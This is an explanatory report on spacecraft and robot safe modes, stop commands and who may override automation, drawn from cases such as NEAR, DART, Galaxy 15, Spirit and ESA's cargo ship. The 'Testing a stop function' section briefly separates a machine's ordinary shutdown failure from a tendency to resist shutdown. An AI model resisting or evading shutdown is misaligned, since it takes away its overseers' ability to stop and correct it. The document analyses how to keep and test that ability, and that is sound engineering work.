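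New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its Pluto flyby. *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015) contains notes from the briefing that followed. Controllers were loading the flyby commands into the main computer's permanent memory while the same computer was compressing earlier data. The two jobs together overloaded the processor, and the spacecraft switched to its backup computer. Because it was not yet in the encounter state, it also stopped its observations and sent a request for help to Earth.

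Controllers lost the spacecraft's signal at about 2 p.m. Eastern time and regained it within 90 minutes, this time from the backup computer. NASA concluded that a timing flaw in the commands people had sent caused the problem, and that the spacecraft had no hardware or software fault. The software still responded correctly, since it had no way to detect that the overload was harmless and would not recur.

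Safe mode then gave the team time to decide how to proceed. Alan Stern, the mission's lead scientist, decided to give up the remaining early observations and concentrate on preparing for the flyby. The mission lost 30 (about 6%) of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach, and none of the 30 was needed for its main scientific goals.

The team had planned the flyby on the assumption that the computer might restart. Recovery in the encounter state would take about seven minutes, so they scheduled every observation needed for the highest-priority results twice, at least seven minutes apart, so that a single restart could not spoil both. They also ruled out further writing to permanent memory during the encounter, which removed the cause of the July overload.

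Controllers sent the commands for 7 to 16 July as a single package, which the spacecraft ran by its own clock. Such commands can change the spacecraft's state and enable or disable its fault rules, so the people who approved the package also approved the exception to safing. The flyby on 14 July succeeded, apparently without a restart, so the evidence for the seven-minute recovery comes from design and testing, not from use at Pluto.

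### NEAR's aborted burn

Some missions let the spacecraft break off even a major event. On 20 December 1998, the NEAR probe, from the laboratory that later built New Horizons, began an engine burn to match speeds with the asteroid Eros but shut the engine down within a fraction of a second. The burn should have lasted 15 minutes and added 650 metres per second.

*The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) reports the review board's findings. The software was set to abort if the sideways acceleration exceeded 0.10 metres per second squared, which would suggest that the engine was pushing the spacecraft off course. The normal start-up jolt probably exceeded 0.15. The monitor averaged four readings before comparing them with the threshold, but at 100 readings per second this filter covered only 0.04 seconds. Engineers had recorded a start-up jolt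 in July 1997, during the engine's only earlier firing, but had not understood what it meant. The board thought the software should have ignored the accelerometers during start-up, or at least used heavier filtering or a higher threshold.

A clean abort might have delayed the mission by one day, because the team had already loaded a backup burn for the next day. But the stored script for an aborted burn lacked a command. After the abort, the spacecraft began a 19-degree turn towards its safe position using thrusters, rather than the reaction wheels (internal wheels that turn the spacecraft as they change speed) it would have gone back to after a normal burn. Controllers lost the signal 37 seconds after the burn began and heard nothing for 27 hours, so they missed the backup burn.

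During the silence, NEAR tumbled, fired its thrusters thousands of times and used 29 kilograms of fuel, enough to change its speed by about 96 metres per second. Its solar panels were turned away from the Sun, so its voltage fell until it switched off its data recorder, which erased the detailed record of the event. The spacecraft eventually steadied itself in its lowest safe mode, rotating once every three hours with its panels facing the Sun.

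The fault protection kept the battery from running flat, and the spacecraft ended up in a state from which people could command it. However, the board concluded that the fault protection's actions had not prevented the long recovery and had possibly made it worse. Investigators ran more than 128 simulations on copies of the flight computers, in which the same actions ended the tumbling quickly. The investigators could account for about the first 47 minutes after the abort but never fully explained why the real spacecraft took so much longer.

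The mission survived because NEAR could reach Eros again. The spacecraft flew past the asteroid on 23 December and took more than 1,000 images. A 24-minute burn on 3 January 1999 then put it on course to return in February 2000, 13 months late and with about a third of the fuel it would otherwise have had. A spacecraft that fails to enter orbit around a planet may also get a second chance, though usually a worse one. Japan's Akatsuki probe failed to enter orbit around Venus in December 2010 and succeeded only five years later.

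As NEAR approached Eros again in 2000, it went into safe mode shortly after turning on its accelerometers for another burn. SpaceRef's *Rescheduled Rendezvous Burn to Keep NEAR on Course* reports that controllers rescheduled the burn for the next day. They had not yet explained the anomaly, so they decided to leave the accelerometers on until the spacecraft was in orbit. The burn only had to slow the approach from about 69 to 29 kilometres per hour, and it could wait a day. NEAR entered orbit on 14 February.

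### OSIRIS-REx's descent to Bennu

NASA's OSIRIS-REx probe had a rule for abandoning its sample collection just before contact. On 20 October 2020, it descended to the asteroid Bennu to collect a sample by touching the surface for about ten seconds. The signal delay was about 18 minutes, so nobody on Earth could stop the spacecraft in time if it drifted towards a boulder.

Bennu was much rockier than expected. The original plan called for a landing site 25 metres in radius, but the largest areas free of hazards were no more than 8 metres in radius. The team therefore had the spacecraft navigate by comparing camera images with landmarks stored on board. They also gave it a hazard map, which NASA's *Natural Feature Tracking* describes as a record of boulder heights and crater depths, with safe and unsafe ground marked in different colours.

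NASA's *TAG Technical Poster* (2020) sets out the final steps. Eleven minutes before contact, the spacecraft fired its thrusters to match its motion to the surface. Nine minutes before, it calculated its position and speed to predict where it would touch down. One minute before, at a height of 5 metres, it compared its latest prediction with the hazard map. It would continue if the predicted spot was safe and back away if not.

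*Contact with Bennu! Flight Performance Versus Prediction of OSIRIS-REx TAG Sample Collection* (2022) reports that OSIRIS-REx arrived within 1 metre of its target and collected a sample on the first attempt. The flight showed that the spacecraft could reach a very small target, but because the spot was safe, the flight did not show how well the escape manoeuvre would have worked.

OSIRIS-REx would have lost little by abandoning a sampling descent. If it backed away in good condition, the team could prepare another attempt, so *R* in the formula was close to *V*. A collision with a boulder, however, could have ended the mission with no sample. Cassini was in nearly the opposite position at Saturn, so a sampling descent and an orbit insertion can reasonably have opposite rules even though both are essential to their missions.

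The descent also shows that a spacecraft may have to act to make itself safe. If it switches things off 5 metres above an asteroid, it will keep drifting down. It has to fire its thrusters and leave, which requires working engines, sensors and software.

### Safe states on the ground

Many machines on Earth have the same problem. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories by what happens to the power that drives the moving parts.

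| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the moving parts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controls cut the power at once, and the machine stops however it can | Off |
| 1 | The machine brings itself to a controlled stop, then the controls cut the power | Off |
| 2 | The machine brings itself to a controlled stop | On |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the drive power off. This suits a factory, where the danger usually comes from movement and somebody can walk over and restart the machine. It also suits a typical industrial arm, whose brakes clamp the joints when the power fails.

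A spacecraft in safe mode is closest to stop category 2, because it stops its activities but keeps the power to turn itself and hold its position. The comparison is loose because the stop categories concern power for movement, not power for the computer and radio. A ground robot can lose all drive power and still report its condition and receive commands.

A two-legged robot has trouble with category 0 because it stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance. If its joints go limp when the power is cut, it collapses. A centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor would take about 0.4 seconds to fall that far freely. If brakes lock the joints instead, the robot topples like a pole. For small angles, a pole whose mass is concentrated at height *h* leans according to

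θ(*t*) = θ₀ cosh(*t* / √(*h*/*g*)),

where θ₀ is the initial lean and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With *h* at 0.9 metres, a lean of one degree grows to 30 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. Real robots have heavier and more complicated bodies, so these are rough figures, but a person standing beside one would have about a second to get out of the way.

A category 1 stop would be better, since the robot could kneel or sit down before losing power. But if a leg motor or the balance software has failed, the robot may be unable to kneel, and standing still under power would be no safer. Designers then have to plan for a fall, by keeping people at a distance or by making the robot fall in a way that does less harm. A four-legged robot is easier to stop safely because it is lower and can often lie down.

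In 2025, ISO, the international standards body, was drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they walk or balance on wheels. It had not yet published requirements that manufacturers could follow. Such a standard will have to define what counts as a safe stop for a machine that cannot stand without power, which IEC 60204-1 leaves to the designer's risk assessment.

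The usual term for a car's safe mode is "minimal risk condition". SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses it for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Whether a stop qualifies depends on the car's surroundings. Stopping in a car park is almost always safe, but stopping in a fast lane risks a collision from behind, and stopping across a junction may block an ambulance. Pulling over is often better, although it requires the car to keep driving with a fault.

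An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how this can fail. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. According to Cruise's recall report, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic. It dragged her about 6 metres. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but here the safe state was to stay still. The error was similar to that of NEAR's software, which had misclassified an ordinary engine start as dangerous.

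A spacecraft in safe mode also usually has a whole team working on it, whereas many driverless cars may need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went out and a number of Waymo's cars stopped in the street. Waymo said that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm, and that the outage produced more requests than its staff could answer promptly. A fleet that waits for human approval needs enough staff for times when one cause stops many cars at once.

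## How operators keep the power to command

A machine in safe mode waits for a command, which has to pass through a chain of equipment before it takes effect. On a spacecraft, this chain includes a ground station, an onboard antenna, a receiver, a decoder and usually the main computer. Any of these can fail, and so can the software that carries out the command. Like steering and heating, the operators' power to command depends on working parts, which engineers have to design and test.

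### The command loss response

JPL treats a loss of commandability as a fault, but a spacecraft cannot detect it directly. If no command arrives, the receiver may be broken, or the controllers may have had nothing to send. Morgan adds a failed ground antenna and radio interference to the possible causes. A command can also turn the antenna away from Earth, as one did on Voyager 2 in 2023.

The monitor therefore measures time. An onboard countdown, the command loss timer, starts at a preset value, usually several days, and every command the spacecraft receives sets it back to that value. If the timer reaches zero, the software starts a response on the assumption that the spacecraft can no longer hear its controllers. On Cassini, the response worked roughly like this:

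1. Run the safe mode response and point the high-gain antenna at the Sun.
2. Wait 15 hours for a command.
3. If none arrives, swap a set of radio units, or change the antenna and the way the spacecraft is turned.
4. Wait five to seven hours for a command.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next configuration on the list.
6. At the end of the list, switch to the backup main computer and begin again.

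If a command arrives at any point, the response stops, the timer resets and the spacecraft stays in the configuration that worked.

Safe mode probably comes first because it can undo many faults without giving up any equipment. If a mistaken command has switched off the main radio units, for example, safe mode selects them again. Pointing at the Sun also helps, since Earth is never more than about six degrees from the Sun as seen from Saturn.

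The waits have to allow for the signal delay. At Saturn, a signal from the spacecraft and the controllers' reply take a total of about 2 hours 46 minutes to travel. A five-hour wait therefore leaves controllers a little over two hours to find an antenna and prepare a command, and the 15-hour wait leaves more than 12. If the waits were much shorter, the spacecraft could move on to the next configuration while a command meant for the previous one was still on its way.

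The length of the countdown involves the same trade-off as any persistence filter. A timer of a few days would run out during the two weeks when Mars is behind the Sun, so Mars mission controllers would have to lengthen it beforehand. But a longer timer also makes a spacecraft with a real fault wait longer before it responds.

JPL risks little by exempting this one response from its rule that responses must stop. If the alarm is false, controllers can end the response with a single command, and if the alarm is real, they want the search to continue. But the response can only get around faults that some other configuration avoids. It would cycle forever if all the spacecraft's receivers had failed, and it needs a working main computer to run on. Morgan's lists of standard protections include a command loss response for Cassini and for the comet probe Stardust, but not for CloudSat, a satellite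 in Earth orbit.

### Flags, thresholds and hardware commands

Once controllers have contact, how much they can change depends on the flags that enable and disable each monitor and response. The 1995 practice published by NASA gives every flag its own parameter, so that switching off one response does not alter another. If several monitors can start the same response, each monitor should have its own flag too, so that controllers can disable the one with the bad sensor and leave the response available to the rest. The spacecraft reports the state of every flag and keeps reporting what a disabled monitor detects, so controllers can check whether they were right to disable it.

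Controllers can also change thresholds. The practice requires that they be able to do this without new flight software for any value likely to change with mission phase, activity, fault history or operating experience. A limit like the one that aborted NEAR's burn is an obvious candidate. Where possible, the monitors and responses sit in rewritable memory so that controllers can replace them.

All these changes need a receiver that is on, as those on New Horizons are by default, and a computer that can process commands. Engineers can also build circuits that decode a few commands without the computer, in case it cannot process them. Reeves and Neilson describe such commands on NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*. The circuits set individual bits in a register, a small store that the flight software reads when it starts up. These commands get through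 even if the software is stuck, but they take effect only at the next restart.

A command that can always stop a machine may also be sent by mistake. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2009) states that "no single command shall result in Spacecraft 'OFF.'" This edition applies the same requirement to spacecraft that have backup equipment and no hardware failures and to those that have no backups or have already suffered a failure.

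Under the rule, controllers can still turn the spacecraft off with two commands. Suppose that one command in 100 fails to arrive and one in 10,000 is a mistake. Requiring two commands raises the chance that an intended shutdown fails from 1% to about 2%, and it cuts the chance of an accidental shutdown to one in 100 million. The second figure assumes that mistakes are independent, but a faulty script containing both commands could still shut the spacecraft down by accident. The trade is clearly worthwhile for a spacecraft that might never restart. It would be a bad trade for an industrial arm beside a person, because a needless stop does little harm and a failed stop could kill someone, so an emergency stop works with one press.

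### DART

In April 2005, NASA flew a spacecraft that its operators could not command. The Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART, unrelated to the later asteroid probe) was supposed to approach an old communications satellite, MUBLCOM, and manoeuvre around it during a 24-hour mission. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the designers gave it no way to receive commands because they considered this "philosophically consistent" with a demonstration of autonomy.

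The trouble began with a satellite navigation receiver that misreported DART's speed by about 0.6 metres per second. The software kept a running estimate of position and speed and compared it with measurements. When the two differed too much, it discarded the estimate and restarted from the measurements, including the wrong speed, so the two drifted apart again. This happened about once every three minutes, and DART kept firing its thrusters to correct errors that existed only in its software. The team had known about the receiver's error but had never installed the fix.

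Ground staff noticed the irregular navigation before the close approach began. They then saw that DART was using far too much fuel and concluded that the mission would end early, but they had no way to intervene.

As DART approached MUBLCOM, it was supposed to pass through a sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres, which would trigger the switch to a sensor that measured distance accurately. It missed the sphere by less than two metres. From then on, it could steer towards MUBLCOM but could not measure the distance between them. The collision avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact but did not prevent the collision, because it used the same faulty data. DART hit MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second, while its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and moving further away.

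Nearly four minutes later, DART calculated that its fuel was almost gone and began its stored departure manoeuvre. The calculation was also wrong, as about 30% of the fuel remained. MUBLCOM returned to operation after an automatic reset.

DART had no command path, so none of the flags or thresholds described above could have helped. A command to hold its distance or leave probably would have helped. Controllers would not have needed to find the cause before sending it, and they had seen the navigation problem more than two hours before the collision. By contrast, omitting the command link is defensible on a rocket with automatic flight termination, because people have only seconds to respond.

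NASA withheld the full investigation report because of export-control rules. The public overview recommends that future spacecraft of this kind have collision sensors independent of their main navigation, but does not list the missing command link among the root causes. Independent sensors might well have prevented this collision, but they would not have let anyone stop the waste of fuel. The philosophical argument for leaving out the link is also weak. Remote Agent was also a demonstration of autonomy, and its controllers' ability to disable it with one command did not diminish its achievement. Goddard's 2009 rules require continuous command coverage during all mission-critical events after a spacecraft separates from its rocket, which a spacecraft built like DART could not provide.

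### Galaxy 15

Galaxy 15, an Intelsat television satellite, had a working command path until 5 April 2010, when it stopped responding to commands and began to drift along the geostationary arc, the ring about 36,000 kilometres above the equator where many communications satellites sit. According to The Space Review, it still kept its antennas pointed at Earth and its solar panels at the Sun, so it could go on receiving and rebroadcasting signals. Weeden (2011), in *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident*, compares it to an open microphone, because it would repeat any signal in its band that reached it, including those ground stations were sending to the satellites it passed.

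Intelsat sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands without effect, SpaceNews reported. Repetition could hardly have helped, because every command ran into the same fault. If each had failed independently, even with a probability of 99.99%, the chance that all of the first 150,000 would fail is

0.9999¹⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000003,

or about one in three million. On 3 May, Intelsat tried sending stronger signals to make the power system malfunction and so shut down the transmitters, but this failed too.

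The company then had to wait for the satellite to lose its orientation and run out of power. It expected this in late August, but Clark (2010) reports in *Galaxy 15 'zombiesat' still alive after expected off date* that Galaxy 15 was still running in mid-September. Physics Today's *Runaway satellite poses threat to other satellites’ broadcasting ability* (2010) attributes the delay to the time the satellite spent in Earth's shadow, which made its momentum system drain more slowly.

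Meanwhile, Intelsat and other operators carried out 15 separate operations to avoid interference as Galaxy 15 passed their satellites, twice at a distance of only 0.4 degrees. They avoided major disruption to customers, but Weeden reports a brief interruption on 6 December to data that another satellite was relaying to the US National Weather Service. Galaxy 15 also carried equipment that improved satellite navigation for aircraft, and it drifted too far to provide this service in Alaska.

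On 23 December, the satellite lost its lock on Earth and its battery ran flat. Intelsat's *Galaxy 15 Status Update* says that the loss of power reset the command unit, "as it was designed to do", and the satellite soon began accepting commands. The recovery let investigators rule out a hardware failure. An electrostatic discharge had disrupted the software in the equipment that handled commands, though the cause of the discharge may never be known. Only a loss of power could trigger the restart that cleared the problem, so the satellite stayed out of control for more than eight months while its power system kept working.

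Intelsat and the manufacturer, Orbital Sciences, responded with three software patches. SpaceNews reported in January 2011 that these should keep the satellite responsive after a similar discharge and shut down its communications payload if it receives no specific ground commands for 21 days. The shutdown uses a command loss timer like Cassini's, but its purpose is to stop the satellite from interfering with its neighbours rather than to start a search for contact. Operators also have a legal duty to be able to silence a satellite. If the timer had been in place in April 2010 and the discharge had not disabled it, it would have silenced the payload around 26 April, about eight months before the drained battery did.

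### Spirit

The Mars rover Spirit landed on 4 January 2004 and began malfunctioning on 21 January, its 18th Martian day, or sol. It could receive commands but could not complete a shutdown.

Spirit stored its data as files in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. A commercial program kept a map of those files in the computer's working memory, and deleting a file did not free its space in the map. The map grew until it had used up all the free memory. The next request for space should have failed, but because of a wrong setting, the system suspended the task that had made the request. Another program checked for suspended tasks, found this one and restarted the computer. After restarting, the computer rebuilt the same map, ran out of memory and restarted again.

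The suspended task also held a lock that kept every other program from using the file system. The shutdown program had to bring the file system to rest before cutting the power, so it waited for the lock. Because the wait had no time limit, the rover stayed on at night, when it should have been saving power, and drained its batteries.

The table shows the attempts to shut Spirit down.

| When | What tried to stop the rover | Needed the locked file system? | Result |
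|---|---|---|---|
| Sols 19 and 20 | Routine shutdown by the software | Yes | Failed |
| Sol 20 | Shutdown command from Earth | Yes | Failed |
| Night before sol 21 | Software response to low power | Yes | Failed |
| Same night | Battery circuit that disconnected the batteries | No | Worked |
| Sol 21 | Shutdown command, after a restart without the flash files | No | Worked |

Controllers could not see any of this directly. To check whether the sol 20 shutdown command had worked, they waited 50 minutes and then commanded the rover to send a "beep", a short radio signal. The beep arrived, so the rover was still on.

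The command decoded by hardware put the rover into what the team called "crippled mode", in which the software ignores the flash files and starts with an empty file system in working memory. The team sent the command repeatedly on the morning of sol 21 and then ordered a restart. At 12:20 local time they commanded a 24-hour shutdown, and this time two beep commands brought no reply. The register lost its contents whenever the power went off, so the team had to send the crippled mode command again each morning. They erased the flash memory and rebuilt the file system on sol 32. Reeves and Neilson write that without crippled mode the mission might well have been lost.

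Another feature had kept the rover reachable in the meantime. After a severe error during start-up, the software delayed the next restart by 15 minutes, then another 15, then an hour, so that controllers had time to intervene. Spirit's command loss timer was of little use because it checked whether commands arrived, and they did, including the shutdown command that failed.

Afterwards, engineers gave Spirit's shutdown program a time limit and set the rover's hardware alarm clock to cut and restore the power if a shutdown could not finish. They also made the software enter crippled mode automatically after repeated restarts. A later rover, Curiosity, had a similar problem in 2013, when flash memory errors prevented its main computer from turning off to recharge. Controllers switched to the backup computer.

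### Testing a stop function

Spirit kept running after its controllers ordered it to stop because a program was waiting for a lock. Its software had no goal of staying on. A failed shutdown is therefore not evidence of resistance until somebody has ruled out an ordinary fault. Operators may also be unable to shut down a machine that has been shown to have no tendency to avoid shutdown.

Testing a stop command on a healthy machine gives limited assurance. If *n* independent attempts all succeed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so 300 successes would put the rate below about 1%. That limit applies only to the conditions of the test. Spirit's shutdown program failed because the file system had failed first, and no number of successful shutdowns with a working file system would have revealed that problem. Testers need to create the faults that would make someone want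 to stop the machine, such as a full memory, a frozen task or a bad sensor, and then send the command.

They also need to consider faults other than complete breakdowns. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) reviews 55 serious software failures in aerospace and finds that about 85% involved wrong output rather than no output. DART, for example, kept navigating with the wrong numbers. The bulletin attributes 40% of the errors to missing code, including code to handle unexpected situations. Tests based only on written requirements are unlikely to reveal these omissions. The incidents were severe, so the percentages may not apply to everyday faults.

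A restart is also an unreliable way to stop a fault, and according to the bulletin it was ineffective at clearing wrong output. Comparing Galaxy 15 with Spirit suggests that a restart works when it erases the memory holding the fault. Spirit's fault kept returning because the files that caused it survived every restart. A test should therefore include faults in stored data.

The length of a test also matters. Spirit's team had run realistic rehearsals on the ground, but these created fewer files than the real mission did, and the schedule had no room for one longer than 11 sols. A longer test would probably have exposed the fault. Analysing the existing data might also have exposed it, because one rehearsal had shown free memory shrinking, but nobody had done that analysis.

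Before testing, engineers can trace everything a stop command depends on and look for parts it shares with the functions it is meant to stop. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center requires backup command paths to be independent, so that the failure of one does not affect the other. It also requires that safe mode remain safe despite the fault that triggered it. Spirit's shutdown command and its low-power response both needed the file system, although they looked like separate ways to stop it. The danger is greatest where one unit does several jobs. An investigation published by MethaneSAT, whose satellite lost contact in 2025, could not determine whether the failure lay in the power system or in a single unit that executed commands, controlled the satellite's orientation and ran its communications. If that unit failed, operators would have lost most means of recovery.

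A test of a command should end with a measurement of its effect from outside the robot. Spirit's team could rely on a missing beep because their radio link had worked earlier that day. Without that earlier contact, silence could also have meant a broken transmitter. On a ground robot, a tester can measure the power at the motors.

Some of these tests are too dangerous to run in space. Goddard asks each project to rigorously assess the risk before deciding whether to test safe mode in orbit, and turning a whole spacecraft off could end its mission. Engineers have to rely mainly on copies on the ground, which may differ from the real machine. Spirit's copies, for example, held a different number of files than the rover did. Testers of a ground robot can usually freeze the control program on the robot itself, press the stop button, and disconnect the power by hand if the button doesn't work.

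## Who may override: crew, controllers, owners and states

Even if a stop command works, someone must have the right to send it. For a crewed spacecraft, that could be an astronaut on board, a controller on Earth, the company that owns the vehicle or the state that registered it. They see different data and face different risks, so they may disagree about what the machine should do.

NASA's technical standard for human-rated spacecraft, those it certifies to carry people, requires that the crew be able to manually override "higher level software control and automation" when the transition to manual control will not cause a catastrophic event (NASA-STD-8719.29, requirement 4.4.2; NASA, 2023). The standard's examples are an automated abort, a configuration change and a mode change.

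### The crew's right and its exception

NASA's requirement 4.4.2 gives the right to override to the crew, defined as the people on board who have trained to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft. It doesn't give that right to passengers or mission control. The right covers decisions about the system as a whole, so the crew need not be able to control every part. According to the rationale for a neighbouring requirement, an astronaut probably could not work the individual valves that meter propellant to an engine, but could use a throttle that moves several of them at once.

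A catastrophic event is the death or permanent disability of someone on board, or the unplanned loss of a major part of the spacecraft that could lead to either. The exception concerns only the transition to manual control. If a capsule in a stable orbit starts an automated return to Earth and the crew think the alarm behind it is false, the clause lets them cancel the return as long as they can take over safely. They don't have to show that staying in orbit is the better choice.

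People on the ground judge the exception before the flight. The programme that builds the spacecraft works with NASA's Technical Authorities, specialists who oversee safety and whose funding doesn't depend on the programme, to decide how to meet the requirement, and they record the decision in the certification plan. In flight, the software may have to apply that decision, for example by locking out manual control during a certain manoeuvre. If a failure occurs that nobody foresaw, the crew will have only the overrides that the designers built in.

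According to its standard, NASA wants an override mostly because it is very difficult to prove that complex software will never behave dangerously, and the crewed system needs a way to limit the harm if the software does. Because people also make mistakes, the standard requires the spacecraft to survive at least one inadvertent action by any operator, including those in a control centre, even after something else has failed.

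These two aims conflict, and NASA has changed the balance between them. According to NASA's 2011 slides on the history of its human-rating rules, the 2003 edition required protection against two human errors of any kind. The astronauts' office objected that some of the protection built into the space station on this principle was overbearing and did little for safety. It also argued that guarding against every kind of error makes a system more complicated, which leads to new errors. NASA narrowed the rule to inadvertent actions in 2005 and reduced the minimum from two to one in 2008.

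An override also needs to work without the failed software. The Space Shuttle carried a fifth computer with independently written flight software for ascent and re-entry, and the crew could select it if an error disabled the other four. The slides describe plans for manual controls in the Orion capsule that would let the crew breathe, communicate and manage critical power without any computer.

### Autonomy from Earth

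Requirement 4.3.9 calls for "autonomous operation" of every function whose loss would be catastrophic. NASA uses "autonomous" here to mean independent of Earth, so the spacecraft has to keep its crew alive without help from mission control. The requirement doesn't limit the crew's right to overrule the spacecraft's software.

The standard's own note on the requirement mentions only communication with Earth, but *HR-39*, a page of guidance in NASA's software handbook, says that designers should also consider a crew who are absent or incapacitated. The spacecraft must therefore be able to make itself safe with no help from anyone. This doesn't weaken the override, because the software can carry on when the crew don't intervene, whether they are unconscious or content with what it is doing.

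*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out NASA's rules for missions beyond low Earth orbit. Once a vehicle has begun its ascent from the Moon, it must be able to finish without the crew or any outside communication, because the crew may be too slow or the forces may briefly incapacitate them. Under the rationale given for this rule, the crew may still override the manoeuvre and steer by hand. The document also sets a goal of making critical functions fully independent of external control, which would further reduce reliance on controllers on Earth.

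### Manual flight and the first 100,000 feet

Under NASA's Requirement 4.5.1, the crew must be able to manually control the spacecraft's flight path and attitude (the direction it points). At a minimum, they must be able to bypass the automated guidance and fly any path that the flight control system can achieve. Choosing from options computed by the guidance software does not meet the requirement. The crew must also have displays, windows or other instruments that show what the vehicle is doing. A vehicle that is working normally must be easy enough to fly to earn one of the top three ratings on test pilots' ten-point scale.

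The exception is the ascent through the atmosphere, roughly the first 100,000 feet (30 kilometres). A rocket there has to stay close to one path and attitude, or the air will overheat it or break it apart. The crew usually can't work out those limits without the guidance system, so under manual control they could only copy what it was already doing, which would gain them nothing.

In 1998, NASA required manual control in all phases of flight, and after several rewrites it adopted this exception in 2008. The slides call the requirement "hotly debated" for the ascent. They also report that every American rocket developed for crews, from the Saturn I to the Shuttle, let the crew steer by hand, but that no crew had ever done so in flight. On the Shuttle, a flight rule forbade it for the first 90 seconds. There is therefore no flight evidence that steering a rocket by hand would save anyone. The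 case for manual control is much stronger in orbit, where the crew usually have more time and the vehicle can tolerate a wider range of motion.

The standard divides powers between crew and ground as follows.

| Action | Crew | Controllers on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Override high-level automation | Yes, if the transition is not catastrophic | No specific clause |
| Operate the crewed spacecraft | Where needed for the mission, or to prevent a catastrophe or an abort | On the same three conditions |
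| Steer the crewed spacecraft by hand | Yes, except in part of the ascent | No specific clause |
| Start an abort during ascent | Yes | Yes |
| Stop an uncrewed craft that is approaching | Yes | No specific clause |

During an ascent, the software must also start an abort by itself when it detects an impending catastrophe. NASA lets the crew and the ground start one too, because they will probably have more data than the automatic system. The standard has no rule for whose decision stands if the crew cancel an automated abort as a false alarm and mission control then orders one. The crew's right to override under 4.4.2 applies to automation, not to commands from the ground, so each programme has to settle the question in its own flight rules.

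### Europe's cargo ship

The European Space Agency (ESA) had to divide authority over an uncrewed spacecraft, the Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), which carried cargo to the International Space Station from 2008. The ATV weighed about 20 tonnes and docked by itself, so a mistake in the last few metres could have killed the station's crew.

Astronauts could not fly ESA's Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), a cargo ship for the International Space Station. ESA's *Safety and autonomy make the ATV unique* (2005) contrasts it with Russia's Progress, which a crew member on the station could take over and steer by remote control. ESA instead required the ATV to stay safe after any two failures and normally to complete its docking after one. Controllers in Toulouse watched its data and gave a "GO" command at planned stopping points.

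The last automatic safeguard was a separate computer, the Monitoring and Safing Unit. ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006) describes how it compared the ship's position and the main computer's performance with stored data. If it found a critical failure or an unsafe approach, it:

1. cut off the main control system;
2. fired thrusters to move the ship away from the station;
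3. turned the ship towards the Sun to keep it powered;
4. left it in a survival mode.

The unit had its own computers, software, batteries, sensors and thrusters, and shared only the propellant with the main system. DART's collision avoidance had failed because it relied on the same faulty data as its navigation, and the separate unit avoided this weakness. Its software was small enough to test thoroughly, at about 15,000 lines out of roughly a million on the ship.

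The unit itself, the controllers in Toulouse and the crew could each set off this escape manoeuvre. According to ESA's *Astronaut's role in mission control*, the crew had a video screen, a few items of data and a panel of 16 buttons, and could order the ship to HOLD, RETREAT, ESCAPE or ABORT. ABORT had the same effect as ESCAPE but used the independent hardware and software, in case the main computers had failed completely.

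The ship's distance determined who should act first. If something went wrong more than 20 metres away, the crew's main job was to report it to the controllers, who had more data and enough time to use it. Within 20 metres, the crew could send the ship away themselves if it left its approach corridor or its safety system malfunctioned. This applies the timing test for onboard responses to people: the better-informed group decides unless there is too little time, in which case the group at risk does.

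According to the ESA article from 2005, the crew's buttons were not necessary to meet the safety requirements, but they gave some protection against failures that ESA's analysis might have missed. They also let the crew keep authority over the vehicle, which was reasonable to want because it would be docking with the craft they were aboard.

ESA tested the escape manoeuvre in March 2008, during the first ATV's flight. Spaceflight Now reports that the ship was more than 10,000 miles behind the station at the time, so it backed away from an imaginary point in space. Controllers in Toulouse sent the command, and the monitoring unit took over. ESA said that the unit performed exactly as expected and that controllers then recovered the ship from its survival mode. The test covered the manoeuvre and the command from the ground, but not the crew's button or the unit's ability to detect a real fault.

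### One veto or several

The controllers commanded the ATV to fly the last few metres of its approach only after the astronauts had authorized it. Either group could interrupt the approach without the other's agreement.

A calculation with invented figures illustrates the benefit of this arrangement. Suppose that the monitoring unit, the controllers and the crew each miss 10% of dangerous approaches and wrongly stop 2% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent.

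| Rule | Dangerous approaches that continue | Safe approaches that stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three can stop it | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| All three must agree to stop it | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

Giving everyone a veto is clearly right if a needless stop wastes a day and a missed danger could mean losing the station. It would be a poor rule for Cassini's arrival at Saturn, where one mistaken veto would have lost most of the mission. As with redundant sensors, extra vetoes also help less if the people holding them tend to make the same errors. A crew and a control room that watch the same faulty display may well miss the same danger.

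Giving everyone a veto doesn't settle every dispute, because people may agree to stop but disagree about how. One may order HOLD while another orders ESCAPE. The ATV's hardware resolved part of this problem, since the escape manoeuvre cut off the main system along with any commands it had been given.

### Orbital Express and robots on the station

During Orbital Express, a 2007 mission by DARPA, the US military's research agency, controllers gradually handed over more authority to the spacecraft. A servicer called ASTRO and a client called NextSat practised separating, docking and transferring fuel and parts in orbit. In the early demonstrations, ASTRO stopped at many points to wait for controllers' approval. As the demonstrations succeeded, the team removed many of these approval points and let ASTRO run longer stretches alone.

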